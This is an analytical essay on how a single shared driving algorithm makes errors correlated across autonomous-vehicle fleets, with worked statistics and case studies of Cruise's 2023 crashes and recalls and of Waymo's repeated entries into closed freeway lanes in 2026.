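# One driving algorithm in a whole vehicle fleet: how rare situations become frequent and errors become systematic

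## Background: what changes when many vehicles share one decision rule

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, without a human driver, within set limits. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis with such a system in 15 American markets. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have competing services, and the Chinese company Baidu operates in China and abroad. Each company develops one system and installs it across its fleet, so thousands of vehicles drive by the same decision rule. The decision rule is whatever in the software determines how a vehicle acts in a given situation, whether engineers wrote it by hand or a learning algorithm derived it from data. The use of one algorithm for many decisions of the same kind is called algorithmic monoculture.

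One human driver brakes for a plastic bag on the road and another drives over it, so they make different mistakes. When one rule drives a whole fleet, the vehicles can all make the same mistake or all respond well.

### From sensors to steering

The software repeats the same steps many times a second. In the first step, perception, it turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions, often with the help of a detailed map. It then predicts where each road user will go in the next few seconds and plans a path and a speed. A controller converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. An error in an early step affects the later ones. If perception labels a person in a yellow raincoat as a road sign, the software predicts no movement and plans a path that leaves no room for any. In *Edge Cases and the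 Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls a similar problem in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain and no construction zones.

Tech Brew reports that the industry is moving from hand-written rules toward learned ones. In the "end-to-end" version, one learned model handles every step from sensor data to driving. Like hand-written rules, a learned model is a file that a company copies to every car, so the fleet still shares one decision rule.

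A system's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive. Within that domain, a car whose software has low confidence can turn to remote assistance, staff at a distance who answer the vehicle's questions or suggest what it should do. They may have to decide whether a traffic light is red. Koopman disputes that this advice is optional, because if the assistant gets the light wrong, the car cannot correct the mistake in time. Remote assistance also depends on the software flagging its own uncertainty, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in the situations it was not trained on.

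When many vehicles run the same software, a defect in it affects all of them, including those that have not failed. In May 2026 water washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, Texas, and the company recalled vehicles, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). In a software recall, a company formally notifies the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of a safety defect in software, and usually fixes it with an update. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the recall over standing water covered more than 3,000 vehicles, only some of which had driven into any.

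Driver assistance steers, brakes or accelerates while a human must supervise and remains responsible. With an automated driving system, by contrast, the car drives and people can sleep (Koopman, 2023, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*). Supervision matters in a fleet because each driver may respond differently to the same software error. A million cars with the same assistance software may make the same error, but if the drivers are watching, some will catch it and others won't, so the outcomes will vary.

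A safety record built up under human supervision loses some of its value when the supervisors are removed. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency brake that works badly in tight curves. Human drivers habitually slow down in such curves, so the problem doesn't appear in crash data until a driverless car takes one faster. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticizes industry safety standards more broadly for retaining assumptions from human-supervised vehicles.

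### How large the fleets are

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and, citing unnamed sources, that it plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (Infobae, 2026). A large part of these rides are in California, where the state regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) adds that nearly half of the miles had no passenger on board. Ride counts therefore understate how much a fleet drives, and cars encounter pedestrians and roadworks whether or not they carry passengers.

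Exposure is the better measure, counted in miles driven or in encounters with a given kind of situation. Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which cites the company's own safety report.

The number of driverless Teslas on the Texas state register grew from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, Texas Public Radio found. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) counted 1,302 Tesla and 1,297 Waymo vehicles there on November 11, but warns that a registered car may not be in service and that the register omits rides and any safety staff on board. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October. It covered about 34 million autonomous kilometers (21 million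 miles) in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese news report on the company's results. That total may include cars with staff on board, so it is not directly comparable with Waymo's.

### The arithmetic of exposure

If an event turns up at a steady average rate, two formulas cover most of what one needs:

expected events = rate per mile × miles driven

chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−expected events)

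An event that a car meets once in 50 million miles on average will happen to someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about once in 4,200 years. Over fifty years of driving, that person has a 1.2 percent chance of meeting it. A million cars driven that much cover 12 billion miles a year and meet it about 240 times, or roughly twice every three days. A speaker in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) made the same point about the lottery, where any one person's chance of winning is remote but somebody wins almost every weekend.

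Waymo's present fleet sits in between. At 50 million miles a quarter it should meet the event about once a quarter, with a 63 percent chance of at least one encounter in any given quarter. Robotaxis also drive much more than private cars. Two hundred million miles a year over 4,000 vehicles comes to some 50,000 miles each, and 20,000 vehicles at that pace would drive a billion miles a year and meet the event 20 times. (A test program, for its part, would need 150 million miles for a 95 percent chance of meeting it even once.)

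As a fleet drives more miles, it can have more accidents even while its accident rate falls. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

A million human drivers who cover the same 12 billion miles on the same roads will also meet the event 240 times a year, so the shared algorithm has not made it more common. The difference is that a single company now faces all 240 encounters, is responsible for them, and can learn from them, while human drivers don't pool their experience.

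The equality holds for external events, such as a fallen power line, but it may not hold for situations that the driving itself causes, because human drivers avoid some of these without thinking, as in the example of the tight curve.

### Same encounters, more similar responses

A shared decision rule makes the vehicles' errors depend on one another. Suppose cars encounter a certain event 240 times a year, and human drivers mishandle it one time in ten, each independently of the others. About 24 encounters a year go wrong, and in nearly all years the count lies between 15 and 33. Now suppose all the cars use one rule, which has a one in ten chance of mishandling the event, and if it does, it does so every time. The expected number of failures is still 24, but the actual number in any year will be either 0 or 240.

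Real fleets are less extreme. Two cars with identical software meet the event from different angles, in different light and at different speeds, so a flaw may cause a failure in one encounter but not in the next. The same software can also have different effects in different vehicle models, and Waymo's registered cars in Texas are a mix of Jaguars and vehicles from the Chinese manufacturer Geely, according to Tesla Mag. The correlation r measures how much the failures of different vehicles go together. It is 0 when the failure of one vehicle gives no information about another and 1 when they all fail or all succeed.

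Let N vehicles face a situation, each with probability p of failing. The expected number of failures is Np whatever r is. For the variance, each vehicle contributes p(1−p) on its own, and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs adds r × p(1−p). The sum is

variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is its square root. With p = 0.01 it comes out as follows.

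| Correlation r | Standard deviation, 1,000 vehicles (mean 10) | Standard deviation, 100,000 vehicles (mean 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 3,147 |
| 1 | 99 | 9,950 |

The top row represents ordinary insurance. As the fleet grows from 1,000 to 100,000 vehicles, the typical deviation shrinks from about a third of the mean to about 3 percent. With r = 0.1, it stays at three times the mean regardless of fleet size. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small sample, removes nearly all the smoothing expected from a larger fleet.

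The daily number of failures can't go below zero, but it can still have a standard deviation of 32 around a mean of 10. This happens, for example, if no vehicles fail on ten days out of eleven and about 110 of the 1,000 fail on the eleventh. Someone who watched the fleet for a week might well see no failures and conclude that it was flawless.

The formula simplifies by giving every pair of vehicles the same r, although two cars in one flooded district surely have more in common than two cars in different states. r is not exactly zero for human drivers either, because black ice can make many of them skid on the same morning.

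It also separates how often vehicles fail (p) from how much they fail together (r), which people conflate in arguments about robotaxis. Waymo's own comparison, reported in El Español, gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. If we accept the company's figures and apply the same reduction to the example, p falls from 0.01 to 0.0018. With r = 0.1, the mean is then 1.8 failures among 1,000 vehicles, but the standard deviation is still 13, four times that of the independent human drivers, whose mean is 10. The fleet is much safer on average, but its number of failures is much less predictable.

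### Why independence fails

No formula gives the size of r on real roads, but there are good reasons to think it is above zero. Kane and colleagues give two of them in a critique of safety arguments based on road testing. Software failures are neither random nor independent, because every copy of a system has the same defects, yet the statistics behind such arguments usually treat failures as both. Errors that tend to occur together because vehicles share software, data, maps or support staff are called correlated errors.

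The other reason is that unusual events themselves arrive in clusters, whatever software the vehicles run. Kane and colleagues list clock changes and leap seconds, extreme weather over one area, coordinated attacks on a security flaw, and holidays such as Halloween, when many pedestrians appear on the same evening in costumes that give them shapes no training set contains. A common shock is a single outside event that affects many vehicles at once.

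This clustering weakens the common argument that a company will notice a fault early and repair it before it does much harm. If the 240 encounters that a million cars have with an event each year are spread evenly, and a repair takes two weeks, about nine happen before the repair is ready. If all 240 fall on Halloween, they all happen before it is ready. Kane and colleagues liken this to a "zero day attack" in computer security, in which attackers use a flaw before a patch exists.

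### Rare, unusual, or missing from the training data

An edge case is a situation that is rare for one vehicle and that the software may lack the design or training to handle. Kane and colleagues treat "rare" as relative to the size of the fleet. Their edge cases are situations that the designers did not capture but that will come up often enough in full deployment to be a problem. They distinguish these from corner cases, which are combinations of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. Such a combination is not an edge case if the system can handle it without special design work.

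In his later essay, Koopman drops rarity as the criterion and considers whether the training data under-represent a situation, however common it is on the street. Dry pavement is sometimes slippery, and this belongs to normal driving, but it happens so seldom that the training data may contain no example. A damp road after rain is ordinary to a person, but a system trained on dry days and wet days may treat it arbitrarily as one or the other. This criterion seems right for a fleet, because every car shares the same gaps in the data. It also weakens "edge case" as an excuse, since a common situation missing from the data will come up every day.

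How many such gaps remain depends on the shape of the distribution. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds, in both of which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion test miles bring up each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveal only 1 percent of them, and after engineers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles. The million-car fleet would still meet nearly 12,000 a year. People in the field call this a heavy tail, meaning that rare events that are negligible individually add up to a significant risk.

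If the tail of rare situations is so heavy that the whole fleet meets each kind of surprise only about once in eight years, the software will usually have changed before the same surprise recurs. Errors still repeat when one weakness causes failures in many kinds of surprise. A detector that fails on people in bright yellow clothing will miss the child in a raincoat, the road worker and the crossing guard, but a list of incidents might record these as three separate edge cases.

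Experts disagree about whether better software can shorten the long tail of rare situations. Ed Olson, head of the autonomous-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting cases one by one does not work, and that a system that can reason about how people behave would need far less data. If he is right, all the vehicles in a fleet would share that ability, just as they share flaws. Koopman is more doubtful. He suspects, though he calls this speculation, that end-to-end learning makes a bad behavior harder to remove once learned.

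### Four effects

Four different things can happen when a large fleet shares a rule, and discussions of robotaxi safety tend to merge them.

*Frequency* depends only on the number of miles driven. A fleet regularly meets situations that one driver would almost never meet, and so do a million human drivers taken together.

*Repetition* means that the same error occurs in one vehicle after another, perhaps months and cities apart, because the vehicles share a decision rule. Human drivers differ in this respect, at least in degree. An error that recurs in the same direction or against the same group is a systematic bias, and it does not average out with more driving. However, a single update can correct the error in every car, if it works.

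*Simultaneity* is the failure of many vehicles within the same minutes or hours. It usually takes a common shock, such as a blackout or a flood. Vehicles don't need shared software to fail together, as happens when a snowstorm hits a city, but a fleet can also share a bottleneck. Koopman urges companies to plan for a power outage that sends a surge of vehicles to the same remote assistants. Fifty stalls spread over a year cause fifty delays, but if they all happen on one evening, they may also keep an ambulance from getting through.

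*Concentration* means that harm falls repeatedly on the same people. Averages can hide this. If a fleet cut injuries in a city from 100 to 50 while injuries among wheelchair users rose from two to four, the total would still look like a success. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* Koopman writes of "risk hot spots", including crashes that fall disproportionately on children or construction workers. He points out that the industry already relies on the idea when it advertises that computers do not drive drunk. Waymo's figures, as reported by El Español, show no hot spot among the broad classes of road user. Compared with human drivers, its vehicles had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists. However, a group of pedestrians whom the sensors detect poorly could fare worse than before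 without changing the pedestrian total much.

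## Cruise's two crash recalls of 2023: rare errors and fleet mileage

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and charged for rides from June 2022. In 2023 it recalled its software twice, each time after a crash involving one of its cars. According to both recall notices, 100 percent of the vehicles covered had the defect.

### A bus hides its own front half

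On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection, pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on April 3, lists three conditions that had to coincide for the software to fail. The car had to perceive both sections of the bus, the rear section then had to hide the front one completely as the bus moved, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front disappearing. The software could then calculate that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, even while the bus was slowing. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

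The sequence of these conditions and its timing were rare, but each condition is ordinary by itself. Buses pull out of stops and slow down all day.

The error had entered the fleet with a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and 300 vehicles had it. Cruise updated all of them within two days and reported no other collision from the same cause. It did not estimate how often the error would have recurred.

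If 300 cars produce one such crash in 70 days, 30,000 cars would produce roughly 1.4 a day. The larger fleet would probably have its first crash on the first day, and if the repair still took two days, about three more would follow, making about four crashes instead of one. This assumes that the company recognized the cause at once. One crash is a weak basis for the rate, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. An error shows up sooner in a larger fleet, and the number of repetitions then depends on how long the repair takes.

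### October 2: up to the first stop

The second crash is much better documented. Cruise (2024) published a report on it by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms worked for Cruise. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents and disputes some of their conclusions.

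At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car without passengers and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. Both drove off when the light turned green. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, about eight seconds before the Cruise car hit her. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. During that time the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived.

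The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Cruise software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. However, it used those paths only to check whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other or where she would end up if they did. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking, 2.9 seconds before the second impact, and its driver later fled.

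As she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the software began to lose track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. About half a second after she landed, the car began to brake in response to an unidentified object that its software treated by default as a possible pedestrian. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had requested braking at the moment she landed, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that the car had sped up instead. Both can be right, because a human driver already going 18 miles per hour when a person fell into the lane would have had little chance of avoiding her, but a more cautious driver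 might have been going slower.

### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. It started again 0.05 seconds later.

After any collision, software called the Collision Detection Subsystem selected one of several responses. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* of November 2, 2023, explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop where it was.

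The subsystem located the impact by checking where the software had been tracking objects just before it. The woman was lying so low and so close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the subsystem recorded a side impact. The prescribed response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car drives to the edge of the road, rather than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

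The car drove on because the subsystem misidentified the location of the impact, which triggered the wrong response. Exponent rules out the explanation that the software no longer recognized a person, because the subsystem treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user.

A second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the maneuver was supposed to end, but the map mislabeled the lane edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car might have stayed there despite the first error. In a fleet, a wrong label on a shared map would affect any car that stops at that spot, whereas an error in the collision software would be present wherever the cars drive.

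The car dragged the woman about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because her body resisted the motion and one wheel spun, which the software registered as a loss of driving capability. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person.

Remote assistance could not prevent this. The contractors in Arizona received a three-second video within seconds of the crash, but the car was already pulling over when they connected, and its design did not require it to wait for them. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman treats this as evidence that looking for faults is too narrow, because a system can work as designed and still lack a function it needs.

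### A rule that is right on average

Most people would pull over after a minor crash. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that public criticism may also have influenced the design, since San Francisco's emergency services had filed dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. The only reason given in the redacted investigation is the wish to reach a "minimal risk condition". This industry term means a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the minimum.

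When is it better to move? Let p be the probability that a person is under the car or caught on it, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of standing still when nobody is there. Moving causes less expected harm if

p × H < (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. This ratio is invented, and people will disagree about it. At that ratio, the car should move after a crash only if the chance that someone is caught is below about 1 in 10,000. The average chance across a fleet's minor crashes in a year may well be lower than that. If so, a company that tests the rule on those crashes will find that moving the car does more good than harm.

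But the average p for minor collisions was the wrong number for this crash. The car had just braked for a possible pedestrian and then run over something with its front wheel, so p was far higher. People follow the same rule of thumb but usually check first, and Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The software had an exception for serious crashes, but the measurement that should have triggered it was least reliable when it was most needed. A person low on the ground in front of the car is hard for the lidar to detect, which makes a wrong location more likely, and a moving car will drag that person. These errors don't average out over many crashes, because they occur mainly in the cases where pulling over does the most harm.

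Koopman argues that the car, which waited less than a second, should have needed at least approval from remote staff before moving again. Requiring approval would delay cars after many harmless collisions and block more lanes in a city that was already complaining about blocked lanes. But a minute's delay is minor compared with the injury it can prevent.

### How often it could recur

Cruise reviewed its past driving data and ran extensive simulations to find out when the same thing could happen again. After about three weeks, on October 26, it determined that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this subsystem every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise gave that range in its report on the November recall, which covered 950 vehicles.

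At that rate, fleets of three sizes would have the following numbers of recurrences. The last column covers the 24 days from the crash to the day Cruise paused its driverless fleet.

| Fleet | Miles a year | Expected recurrences a year | In 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 cars at 50,000 miles each | 47.5 million | 0.5 to 5 | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| 4,000 cars at 50,000 miles each | 200 million | 2 to 20 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
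| 1 million cars at 12,000 miles each | 12 billion | 120 to 1,200 | 8 to 79 |

In the first row, each of the 950 cars drives as many miles as a busy taxi, a mileage Cruise's fleet had not reached. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The car that dragged the woman had about 5,091 miles on its odometer. At Cruise's estimated rate, the chance of such an event in that distance is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000.

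In a fleet of a million cars, the same defect would cause a serious collision every three days at best and about three a day at worst. No company would knowingly let that continue for a year, so the last column is more realistic. Even in that column, between 8 and 79 more people could be hurt before the cars stop if the investigation takes as long as it did at Cruise.

A single event in five million miles gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from once in 900,000 miles to once in 200 million at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The simple estimate of one in five million is probably too high, because people choose which event to count after it has happened. Many kinds of bizarre crash are possible, and whichever kind a fleet eventually has will look more common than it is. If Cruise's range is correct, the chance of seeing this kind of crash within five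 million miles was between 5 and 39 percent, so the company was somewhat unlucky.

Road experience alone therefore could not narrow the range to a factor of ten. Cruise must also have used the review of comparable situations and simulation to estimate three things: how often a person ends up low in front of the car, how often the software mistakes the impact for a side impact, and how often the car then drives off. Simulation can help with the second estimate if it reproduces what the lidar detects when a body is almost touching the bumper, but this is also where the real sensors failed. The recall report does not give the three estimates or the number of simulated crashes, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate affects the result most.

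The estimate also applies only to one defect, on the kinds of road where Cruise operated. A million private cars would spend much of their time on highways, where there are few pedestrians, so the bottom row of the table may be too high. But another defect could lead to a similar injury that the estimate doesn't include. The recall update addressed only the response after the impact. Cruise wrote that with the update, the car would have remained stationary after its first stop on October 2. It would presumably still have hit the pedestrian.

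### From one crash to the whole fleet

On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick repair. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data on the cars' overall safety did not justify it. According to Quinn Emanuel, Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Other staff described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman, however, considers it quite foreseeable that one vehicle will throw a pedestrian into the path of another.

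The decision may have been defensible, because Cruise later estimated that the risk of a second such crash within three weeks was small. But Vogt did not have that estimate yet, and a good overall record gives little information about a newly discovered defect. Five million miles without an earlier pedestrian injury were too few to establish that a dragging would happen less than once in 10 million miles.

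Cruise also failed to tell its regulators plainly what had happened. By the morning of October 3, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, the company tried to play the full video and waited for questions. Connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's first two written crash reports to NHTSA also omitted it, and its press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. City officials, who saw the video without interruption, noticed the second movement and asked to see it again. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment and found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, though it did not interview the regulators.

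On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). One ground was Cruise's omission of the 20-foot drag, which the department classed as misrepresenting safety information. The other was the behavior of the car, which had been operating under the commercial permit, but the department said in its order that this behavior also raised concerns about the vehicles under the testing permit. A license office would have no reason to suspend a thousand human drivers because one of them had dragged a pedestrian, but it is reasonable to draw conclusions about other vehicles from one car's behavior when they all share a decision rule. That is also why the omission mattered so much to the regulators.

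Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24 percent of its staff. The injured woman survived and will reportedly receive between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion, and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars.

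## Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes: the same error in several vehicles

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across a center turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. There were no injuries and little damage. The two collisions led to Waymo's first recall, announced in February 2024 and covering 444 vehicles.

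Waymo explained that its software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. A vehicle usually moves in the direction it points, but a towed pickup follows the tow truck, so a prediction based on the pickup's own heading will put it in the wrong place.

The other car met the same pickup at the same odd angle and ran the same software, so it probably made much the same prediction. Other drivers presumably got past the pickup without trouble. The first collision was a strong sign that the next Waymo car would also hit the pickup, but at most a hint to other drivers that the pickup was hard to judge.

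Few Waymo cars were likely to meet the pickup because it was moving, but a closed freeway lane can stay in place for hours while one car after another drives up to it.

### Thirteen entries on three days

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September.

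On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more such entries followed on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day, until it had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo gave this chronology in its filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

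Press accounts such as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) report 13 entries into closed freeway lanes, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Twelve of the 13 happened on just two days.

Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo in May, told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighborhood.

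### What the software got wrong

Waymo said the cars entered the closed lanes because the software wrongly prioritized other freeway hazards, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognize the zone is a perception error, in which the software doesn't interpret a row of cones as a closed lane. If the planning software gives too much weight to another hazard, the car may detect the cones and still drive between them. The filing doesn't name the other hazards or give the number of cars that made each error.

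A recall that Waymo had filed six weeks earlier, over flooded roads, may be a clue. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. Stopping in fast traffic is dangerous, so a rule that discourages it is usually right. Perhaps the software applied the same rule in construction zones, where driving on was more dangerous than stopping. If this guess is correct, the error resembles the one caused by Cruise's rule of pulling over after a collision, which was sensible after most collisions but did serious harm after one.

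Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on June 8, and the company filed it on June 17. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that had the fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect.

The update addressed both explanations. In the July 2 amendment to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one. It began installing the software on June 16, the day before it filed the recall, and all the cars had it by June 29.

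Waymo reported that freeway driving began to resume on June 25. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on July 29. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

### October and November

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). These presumably include the three cars that drove into one active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. Waymo then narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive on freeways so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, on November 9, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed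 with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). This brought the total since the start of October to eleven.

A different kind of incident occurred on November 6 on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic (a "traffic break") so that debris could be cleared from the road. A Waymo car drove past the waiting vehicles and tried to get around the patrol cars, briefly using the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

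The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo describes this improvement as applying only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen without cones or roadworks, so the improvement may not have applied. If so, the update covered the situation that had caused the trouble in May but not a similar one.

On November 11 the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, using rules it adopted in April. The order restricts the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*‘Hazard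 to Public Safety’*) that the November incidents happened after the May 18 entries had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

The order still allowed Waymo to operate on city streets, whereas Cruise had lost its driverless permits altogether in 2023. On the day of the order, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California has no authority over freeways in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but the cars there had the same weakness.

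Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. CarScoops reports that at the end of November the company was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed the directions of an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on November 6.

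There were 13 entries in the spring, before the June update, and 11 in the autumn. The rate per freeway mile may have fallen, since Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had opened freeway service in Austin, but we can't tell because the counts come without freeway miles. The autumn entries do show that a good part of the problem remained in every car after the update.

### Why the entries cluster

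If the thirteen spring entries had been independent, and each equally likely to fall on any of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would be about 1 in 2 million. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that period, so the real number of days was smaller. Even with only ten days, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

The variance formula from the background section turns this into a rough estimate of the correlation. When failures are rare, it simplifies to

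variance / mean ≈ 1 + (N − 1)r

Over the 38 days, the mean was 0.34 entries a day, and the variance was about 5.5 times the mean. If the cars were independent, this ratio would be close to 1. With N = 3,871 cars, a ratio of 5.5 gives a correlation r between pairs of cars of about 0.001.

This correlation looks negligible, and nobody could detect it by comparing two cars. It is so low because most pairs of cars are in different cities or not on a freeway. It is probably much higher among cars that approach the same row of cones. Three dates are very little data for an estimate, but the figure illustrates how seven failures can occur in one day even when the correlation across the whole fleet is tiny.

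The most obvious cause of such clusters is that a closure stays in place for hours. Every car that arrives during that time encounters the same cones with the same gaps, and the same software tends to respond the same way.

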